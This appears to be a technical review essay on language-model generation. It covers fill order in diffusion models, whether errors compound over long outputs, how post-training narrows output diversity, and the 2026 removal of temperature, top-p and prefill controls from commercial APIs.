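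Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Flexibility Trap* that filling the most confident positions first tends to postpone the forks. The models left words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since" blank until they had written the text that followed. That text had then already determined which word would fit, so the entropy at these positions was much lower than in left-to-right writing.

When the models had only one attempt at a problem, the two orders performed about equally well, and the flexible order often did slightly better. With more attempts, left-to-right order found more solutions. Ni and colleagues gave the model LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing from left to right, and 0.6% only in the flexible order. Earlier work had found flexible orders better for sudoku and similar puzzles,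 so the result may not apply to every kind of problem.

*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a program that can use either of two Python libraries, numpy or statistics. Suppose the model gives each library a 50% probability on the import line, but gives numpy 90% in the body. If it fills in the import first, half the programs use each library. If it fills in the body first, 90% use numpy, and the import has to match. Raising the ordinary temperature doesn't change which part comes first.

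They therefore made the order partly random, controlled by a separate temperature. If one blank has a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.5, the usual rule always fills the 0.9 blank first. With the separate temperature set to 1, the new rule fills the 0.5 blank first 0.5/1.4, or 36%, of the time. On four sets of mathematics and programming problems, the new rule brought pass@k close to that of left-to-right writing for two models, with one exception. A completely random order did much worse on the programming problems, so it helps to keep some preference for confident blanks.

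*Fork-dLLM* (Frković, Jazbec and Naesseth, 2026) uses left-to-right order only where the model is uncertain. It fills every blank for which the model's confidence is above a threshold, and if there are none, it fills the leftmost blank. In a test on HumanEval with the usual confidence-based rule, steps at which no blank passed the threshold produced about an eighth of the tokens but accounted for nearly half of the total entropy. The new rule matched left-to-right writing on pass@k while running the network one-third to one-half as often.

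Frković and colleagues also found that the usual confidence-based rule did much better than earlier comparisons had suggested once they tuned its temperature and threshold together. Part of the gap that Ni and colleagues reported may therefore come from the settings rather than the order. The new comparison, in contrast, favors the confidence-based rules, because Frković and colleagues reported the best settings for those rules but kept left-to-right writing at a temperature of 0.6.

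## Whether errors compound over long outputs, 2015 to 2026

If each mistake in a text makes further mistakes more likely, a model that writes good paragraphs may still be unable to write a correct book or finish a long task. Researchers first treated this compounding of errors as a flaw in training. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it was a basic limit of writing one token at a time.

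### Exposure bias

Teacher forcing, the usual way to train a language model, uses only prefixes of real text. When the model generates text, the prefix also contains any mistakes the model has already made. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If those mistakes make later predictions worse, errors can accumulate as the text gets longer.

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, randomly replaces some of the human tokens in the training prefixes with tokens that the model predicts. The probability of keeping each human token starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. But the target is still the next word of the human text, which may not fit the altered prefix. If the text is "I ate an apple" and the model's "a" replaces "an", the training rewards the model for continuing "I ate a" with "apple".

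The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability e at each step while it is in situations that the expert also met, and that after its first mistake it may get everything wrong. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t spoils at most the T − t + 1 steps from there on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

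e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ eT²/2

Doubling the length quadruples this number. With e = 0.001, it is about 5 bad steps in 100 and 20 in 200, whereas a program that always recovered at once would average 0.1 and 0.2. To fix this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011 that the learner act and the expert supply the right action in the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites their work to explain why small errors grow in AI agents, which use a language model to carry out many-step tasks. But the quadratic bound covers the worst case, and only experiments can show whether language models come near it.

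### Recovery from a damaged prefix

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Using plain sampling, they had it continue prefixes taken from real articles and prefixes it had written itself. If mistakes build up, the continuations of real text should score higher, and the gap should widen as the prefixes get longer.

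The model wrote about equally well whether it was continuing real text or its own. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the score after real text divided by the score after the model's own text stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 on all five measures of quality and diversity. Shuffling the words of a real prefix had a limited effect, with the BLEU score after the original 6% higher than after the shuffled version at 20 words and 10% higher at 60. Even after a prefix of random words, the model returned to something like ordinary sentences. He et al. called this a "self-recovery ability" and concluded that the field might have overestimated exposure bias.

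These scores measure how closely the next 10 or 20 words resemble Wikipedia text in general. They would detect text turning into gibberish, but not a wrong birth date followed by a fluent biography that fits it. False claims of that kind can lead to more false claims, as happened with chatbots in 2023, so text can become fluent again without becoming accurate.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun's argument is about correctness. He presented it in March 2023 in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, then a text of n tokens is correct with probability

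P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, that is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% at 10,000.

The formula assumes that every token has the same error rate. This is false, since many tokens are word endings or punctuation that the model gets right almost every time. But correcting this assumption alone changes little. If one token in ten has an error rate of 0.01 and the others are always correct, a 1,000-token text is correct 37% of the time.

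The independence assumption matters more. If e is 0.0001 on half of all topics and 0.0019 on the other half, the average is still 0.001, but 18% of 10,000-token texts are correct, nearly all of them on the easy topics.

The formula also leaves out correction. If the model repairs nine in ten errors later in the text, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 per token, and 37% of 10,000-token texts end up correct.

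A more general version of the formula needs none of these assumptions:

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

Here eₜ is the probability that the model makes an error at token t that it never repairs, given that it made no such error earlier. The formula follows exactly from the chain rule, so the dispute is about how eₜ changes along the text. If eₜ stays constant, LeCun's exponential decay follows. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, doubling the length only multiplies the probability of a correct output by a fixed factor. If it grows, that probability falls faster than exponentially. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that the decay is at least exponential when the error rate never drops below some fixed level and later tokens can't undo an error. LeCun's critics deny both conditions.

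Even taken at face value, the formula has an optimistic side, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out. Solving it for the length at which a model succeeds half the time gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e)

or 69 steps at an accuracy of 99% per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of short questions, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

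### A few tokens that matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only a few tokens carry real risk. They divide a text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates, which leaves the first factor. The result then depends on how fast k grows with the length of the text. With e_key = 0.01 and e_non = 0:

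| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Fixed at 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The 9% is the measured share of tokens in natural text whose prediction depends noticeably on distant context. If that share holds at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the decay is exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly or stops growing, because they argue that even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. They cite a method that compresses away 99% of a model's context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result shows how much earlier text a model needs to keep, but it doesn't show how many decisions a long output requires. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together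 on one benchmark.

Their other main evidence is that sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that uniform errors could not produce such a gain. But random errors would mostly lead to different wrong answers, while correct solutions would agree, so voting would help under LeCun's formula too.

### Accuracy at increasing lengths

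Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LongProc*, gave 23 models six tasks with exact instructions, such as copying data from a web page into a table or following a route through a list of city connections. The answers needed up to about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The average scores of five of the models, out of 100, were:

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
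| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.6 | 57.5 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |

Larger Llama models did better at every length, and the distilled 70B model did better than the ordinary one.

The route task allows a rough test of LeCun's formula, because one wrong city makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-4o got 98% of the short routes right. With a constant error rate per token, it would have scored 92% at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 5,800, the average length of the longest routes, but it scored 77% and 34%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got 97% of the short routes right, did better than predicted, scoring 96% and 81% instead of 89% and 70%. These predictions are uncertain, since each rests on two or three failures in 100 problems. The prompts also grew from 1,200 tokens to 12,000, so output length was not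 the only thing that changed.

Ye and colleagues also divided the longest answers into quarters and supplied the correct text of all earlier quarters before testing each one. Accuracy was still lower in the later quarters, so length reduces accuracy even when the earlier text contains no mistakes.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured the shape of the decline. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat one simple operation N times without tools. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table). They used about 100 problems at most lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every position was right.

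A constant error rate fitted none of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and then dropped steeply, reaching 50% at lengths between 7 and 344. A formula in which the error rate itself grows with length fitted much better:

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

With α = 1, accuracy decays exponentially. The fitted values of α ran from 1.003 to 1.10, and even a value slightly above 1 makes accuracy fall much faster as N grows. With β₀ = 0.0005 and α = 1.02, accuracy is 94% at N = 50, 70% at 100 and 0.6% at 200, whereas a constant error rate of 0.0005 would still give 90% at 200. Three other formulas with a steep drop fitted about as well, so the data show a steep drop but don't determine its exact form.

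Hou and colleagues infer that earlier errors make later ones more likely, though they describe the mechanism as an open question. Their curves could also look the same if no error influenced another and a longer string simply made every position harder to get right. In the letter task, no position depends on any other, so a model could recover from each error immediately. Each reply also contained ten problems, so the full output was about ten times as long as N.

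### Errors planted in the history

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of errors from that of length. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the user sends a message naming a word, and the model replies after adding that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. But even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, more than half of the runs contained a mistake by turn 15. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

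Sinha and colleagues then wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A reply counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake was not counted again. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that a model trained to continue text in the style of its context will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes, much as it prolongs a repetition loop.

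Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but all three got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of these errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier replies, and the software had removed the earlier reasoning from the history, so they may have worked out each turn afresh. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may also have made the models less likely to continue a pattern.

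Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps.

Other experiments confirm that errors in the context do harm, but suggest that reasoning corrects for them less fully. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by placing failed attempts at reasoning problems in the context before asking for a new solution. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new solutions tended to contain structurally similar errors. External feedback did not fully remove the effect. A complete but faulty argument about the same problem is probably harder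 for a model to disregard than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

A model's confidence also does little to protect it from earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on a question sometimes poorly predicted its accuracy after wrong earlier turns. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation over 50 science questions was 0.30 after two wrong turns and about zero after ten. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) planted errors in models' long answers and again found that length and errors had separate effects. Errors across the whole earlier answer had about twice the effect of errors in its last ten items.

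*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored the parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag codes it had already seen. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it made no counting mistakes, and its accuracy at copying and addition showed no clear decline. Mistakes about repeated codes rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it, partly because codes from hundreds of steps back could recur only late in the run. So even within one task, there may be no single error rate that grows with length.

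Serval then planted one wrong count, ten too high, at around step 100. In all 20 runs the model counted on correctly from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. In another test, irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, and the repeated reminder prevented them all. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Only 8 of 15 runs stayed correct for the next five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. The experiment used one small model and an unusually easy count, and the reminders came from a program that already had the right answer.

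### How long a task models can complete

Leading models now finish tasks far longer than any in these experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the method fits a curve predicting each model's chance of success from the human time. Early in 2026, the horizon on software tasks was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week,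 and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

The individual figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

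These doubts don't much affect the comparison with LeCun's formula. If a week-long task takes a million tokens, a model that succeeds half the time makes, on average, at most one fatal, unrepaired error per 1.4 million tokens or so. A model probably couldn't reach that rate without finding and fixing most of its mistakes.

Accuracy still falls steeply on other long tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the first half of 2026 on 68 data analyses, averaging 33 requests each, in a Python environment. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of an analysis, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48%. Between 52% and 69% of the failures were errors specific to long work, such as building on an earlier wrong result or losing track of which version of a definition applied. Later requests also depended on more of the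 earlier results, so they would have been harder even without earlier errors. Models that took more steps weren't consistently more accurate. Code that used the wrong subset of the data still ran without an error message, and the models weren't told when an earlier answer was wrong.

### Checks, tools and context management

Checking a text partway through can greatly reduce the number of tokens needed to produce a correct one. Under LeCun's formula with e = 0.001, only one in 22,000 attempts at a 10,000-token text is correct from start to finish, so getting one correct text takes about 220 million tokens on average. If the text is divided into ten blocks of 1,000 tokens, and each block is tested when it is finished and rewritten if it fails, each block takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole text takes about 27,000 tokens. With blocks of a fixed length, the number of tokens needed grows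 in proportion to the length of the text instead of exponentially.

This requires a perfect check. If the check passes 5% of the faulty blocks, 92% of the accepted blocks are correct, and all ten are correct only 44% of the time. Accuracy again decays exponentially with length, at a rate that depends on how often the check misses an error. In programming, a compiler and tests can catch many errors with little effort, which is one reason long software tasks suit models well.

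Another check is to repeat each step and keep the majority answer. At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets through 196 steps without error 14% of the time. With three tries per step and independent errors, this rises to 94%. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) sampled the basic operations repeatedly so that a model could complete MD5, a procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. But voting can't fix a mistake that most of the samples share, and in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, voting on each turn helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly.

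Context management limits what the model reads. When Sinha and colleagues showed the model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer because its context contained fewer old errors. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but it would fail in an analysis that returns to a definition from 20 requests earlier. *LEAD* (2026) found that shortening the context improved reliability less than giving the model each step as an isolated problem.

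Hou and colleagues tested this kind of division on the Pauli strings. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro was right half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. With a constant error rate, dividing the task would not have helped, because the accuracies of the parts would multiply to the accuracy of the whole. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it combined the parts. Even when all its partial results were correct, it combined them wrongly 18% of the time with two parts and 24% with three.

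Models are less dependable at checking their own work. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total before each turn. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on agents, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which would be harder for them to find.

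Some work is also hard to check partway through. Majumdar's analysis suggests that a checker can catch errors early when correctness depends mostly on nearby text, as with syntax and types in code, but not when it depends on the whole, as in a poem. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. For example, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful.

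## How post-training narrows the range of outputs, 2022 to 2026

A base model can continue a prompt in the style of almost any document in its training data. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers more uniformly, and many texts the base model would sometimes write become very rare. Most developers follow some version of the stages OpenAI described in 2022. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, it learns to write the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare two. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

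### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of options a model has per token. For texts of N tokens, it is

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the distribution over whole texts, with natural logarithms. The effective number of texts is exp(H), and B is the number of branches at each step of a perfectly even tree with that many texts. The toy tree from the first section has six texts with an entropy of 1.62, or about 5.0 effective texts. Each is two tokens long, leaving out the end-of-text token, so B is the square root of 5.0, or about 2.2.

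A real model has too many possible texts to compute H directly, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 texts per prompt and averaged the entropy along them. They used a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, so the least likely tokens don't count towards B.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training usually divided the branching factor by two to five. The reduction was largest at the start of a text, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. If sustained over ten tokens, that drop would reduce the number of effective openings from about 62 billion to about six. Model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt had smaller effects.

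The branching factor also tended to fall as a text went on, even in base models given a string of random characters as a prompt. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of the context with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. A model's own words therefore narrow what comes next, with or without post-training. Post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper. Surprises can widen the range again. In a simulated agent task, news that part of the plan had failed raised the branching factor, though less in heavily post-trained models.

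### How much the decoding rule still matters

The decoding rule has little effect when a model has few plausible next tokens. A branching factor of 1.2 could mean, for example, that one token has a probability of 95.5% and another has 4.5%. Top-k sampling with k = 40 leaves this distribution unchanged, and lowering the temperature to 0.7 only raises the first token's probability to 98.7%.

Yang and colleagues checked the effect on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared a mild setting (temperature 0.6, p = 0.9) with plain sampling:

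| Model | Mild setting | Plain sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

At each size, the base model lost the most accuracy. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a fifth of its accuracy, slightly more than the 70B base model, so the paper's summary that post-trained models typically vary by less than 10% understates the variation in small ones. La Rosa found that some post-trained models also collapse at temperatures slightly above 1.

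Yang and colleagues recommend branching into separate answers early, while the branching factor is still high. They cut a distilled reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and had it write a new continuation, and accuracy dropped sharply. Narrowing alone can't explain the drop, because a new continuation of the model's own prefix has the same distribution as the original, so average accuracy should stay the same unless the settings or the choice of answers differed. Branching early still makes sense for variety, because answers with the same first 200 tokens also share any choices made in them.

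### Borrowing words from a post-trained model

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model towards certain stylistic words, such as "Sure", and that these lead to narrow continuations the base model already contained. They tested this with a method called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each text, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word whenever the base model's most probable token had a low probability. Most of these supplied words came early in the text, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them.

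A few words from a weaker model can therefore move a base model into a much narrower range of outputs. It is less clear that the style of those words causes the narrowing, because the smaller model supplied them exactly where the base model had the most options, and the branching factor of ordinary base-model text falls with length anyway.

### Sameness within and between models

The branching factor measures choices of tokens, so it can't show whether a model's answers share the same ideas. To look at ideas more directly, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, chose 100 requests from a collection of 26,070 open-ended ones that people had sent to chatbots. They had each model answer each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 with p = 0.9. The paper gives details for 25 models. Another network converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents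 its meaning, and the researchers compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs came from different requests. Answers to the same request share a subject, which raises their similarity even when they are original. Human answers to the same requests would have been a better comparison.

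Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. The 25 models' 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two visible groups. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Using several companies' models adds less variety than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output as possible causes, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to check.

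A looser decoding rule lowered the similarities only somewhat. With min-p at a temperature of 2, 61% were still above 0.8, and 81% were above 0.7.

### Where the sameness comes from

Preference training was an obvious suspect, because its mathematics favours concentration. The usual objective rewards high ratings and penalizes moving far from the earlier model. Its best solution gives each text a probability proportional to

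P_old(text) × exp(r / β)

where r is the text's rating and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier distribution. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a rating that is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the better-rated answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the two split their joint probability 88% to 12%. Answers with equal ratings keep their relative probabilities. The narrowing thus depends on how far apart the ratings are, and the ratings may exaggerate small differences. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments for each of many answers. They found that reward models, which predict such ratings during training, matched people less well on answers of similar quality about which people disagreed.

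Measurements at each stage more often show a larger effect from instruction tuning than from preference training. In a set of models that other researchers had trained from the same base, Yang and colleagues found that instruction tuning cut the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35. Two methods of preference training then lowered it only to 2.17. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, instruction tuning caused a 42% drop and preference training a 21% drop. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the drops were 15% and 26%, so the stage with the larger effect varies between models.

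In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) repeated Jiang and colleagues' test on four models after each stage of post-training. For most requests, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 after instruction tuning, and later stages raised it only slightly. The comparison left out the base models, which don't reliably answer requests, so it couldn't show whether instruction tuning had created the similarity or whether it was already present in the base models.

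Samanta, Holtzman and West studied this step in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), using tasks whose possible answers are easy to count, such as picking a random digit. They introduced each of 15 tasks with 100 different openings, from playful to formal, and collected 2,000 answers for each. The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. For example, one opening produced mostly 7s, while another favoured 1. After instruction tuning, the model produced nearly the same distribution of answers whatever the opening, and that distribution closely matched the one a particular opening had already produced in the base model. Later training mostly concentrated the probability further on the same answers.

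The paper compares this to a liquid crystallizing around a seed. The researchers chose the seed as the closest of 100 distributions, so some resemblance was likely by chance. The stronger evidence is that the instruction-tuned distributions were far closer to the seed than many of the base model's distributions were. The pattern was less clear for random numbers from 1 to 500, where probability did not concentrate on the seed's most probable numbers.

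Fortier and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning could introduce a new preference. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they would test or using the images they expected. The model nevertheless had a favourite image for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data:

- If it used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic.
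- If it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%.
- If it compared the topic to food, the model never picked up the image. After training on "Time is a sandwich", it still compared time to a river in 48% of answers.

The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times. Commercial training sets are far larger, and a habit that appears in thousands of examples could have an effect that a single example does not.

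Prompting alone could also make base models' outputs more alike. Given a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B used images ranging from rubber bands to worms. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before this opening, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The effect was weaker for other topics, such as nostalgia, where the most common image appeared in only 16% to 31% of answers.

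These results are consistent with the idea that the base model already contains the narrow distribution, instruction tuning makes it the default, and preference training usually sharpens it. But the base model also contains varied distributions, so post-training determines which kind of answer a user normally gets. Recent base models may also have learned to write like assistants from chatbot text in their training data. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge. They didn't examine the training data in detail, and their experiments on base models were limited to metaphors and to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

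### Asking for several answers at once

If the varied answers are still in the model, a different request may bring them out. In verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that the most likely list contains different answers, even when one answer is by far the most likely reply to a single request. A model that compares time to a river in 87% of separate answers will do so five times in a row about half the time, but five river metaphors would be an odd reply to a request for a list of five metaphors.

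The method needs no access to the network or its settings. It uses more tokens, since the model writes five answers for every one the user keeps. The model can't write them in parallel because each answer depends on those before it. The model also generates the probabilities in the reply as text, so they may not match how often it would give those answers if asked separately.

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that asks for several answers one after another in a single conversation, without probabilities. They also tried rewording the request. They plotted every method by variety and quality and counted how often each was on the frontier, where no other method did better on one without doing worse on the other. The best prompting method accounted for only 2.4% of the frontier. Methods with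 an adjustable setting can supply many points, so the count favours them and doesn't show that asking for several answers fails. Rewording alone does look weak, since Jiang and colleagues also found that paraphrased requests produced some identical phrases.

### Combining a base and a post-trained model

Wang and colleagues' method, BACo, switches between a base model and its post-trained version as it writes. This might help because, in their first measurements, the base model's answers varied more but received lower grades. Ten answers to the same request averaged 8.1 different meanings from the base model, Llama-3-8B, and 2.6 from the post-trained version. Another network graded the answers, and the averages were 1.3 for the base model and 7.6 for the post-trained one.

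In its most successful version, BACo chooses a model for each word as follows:

1. If the post-trained model's most probable token is punctuation or formatting, that model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most probable token has a probability below a threshold, the base model writes the word.
3. In all other cases, the post-trained model writes it.

Nudging does the reverse, giving the uncertain steps to the post-trained model. Raising the threshold in BACo takes more words from the base model and increases variety. The base model contributes most at the start of a text, where post-training narrows the range of outputs most.

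Wang and colleagues plotted variety against quality for each method and measured the area under the curve, averaged over 22 pairs of measures. BACo scored 0.40, nudging 0.26 and the post-trained model at different temperatures 0.19. On one of the three datasets, however, choosing between the two models at random scored 0.45, close to the 0.47 of BACo's best version. Random switching mainly varied the wording, and it did much worse on a measure of how many different meanings the answers had.

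Four expert raters preferred BACo to the post-trained model for variety on 79% of the requests in one dataset and 64% in another. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.0 against 2.8 and 3.8 against 3.4 on a five-point scale, although the automatic grades were almost equal. On Jiang and colleagues' test, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 15% of BACo's results had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p at the same quality and 5% for nucleus sampling. BACo's share of clearly different answers was nearly double min-p's, but most of its answers were still similar.

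BACo runs two models together, so the user needs access to both. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom offer the base versions. With high thresholds, BACo also tends to end texts too early, because one of the two models produces the end-of-text token. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting short outputs and restarting them.

### The withdrawal of sampling controls in 2026

During 2026, users of leading closed models lost temperature, top-p and top-k, the usual settings for varying output. According to Anthropic's migration guide, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, a request that changes any of these from its default returns an error. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates that model's launch to April 16. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the same rule, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also reject these settings.

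Google (2026) deprecated the three settings on July 21, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models ignore them. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which covers a model from September, also tells developers to remove them. OpenAI restricts the temperature setting too.

Anthropic and Google have also stopped supporting prefilled replies, in which a developer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Prefilling let developers directly control the opening tokens, where post-training narrows the range most. They could start ten answers with ten different words, or skip an opening such as "Sure". Anthropic dropped the feature with Opus 4.6, before it removed the sampling settings, and Google's models have rejected prefilled replies since Gemini 3.6 Flash.

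The companies don't explain in their guides why they made these changes. Anthropic recommends steering its models through the prompt and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Google likewise recommends explicit instructions for more predictable answers. A developer who objected on Google's forum, in *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, assumed that safety was one motive, since a prefilled opening can be misused. Someone who replied said a Google developer had recommended better prompts.

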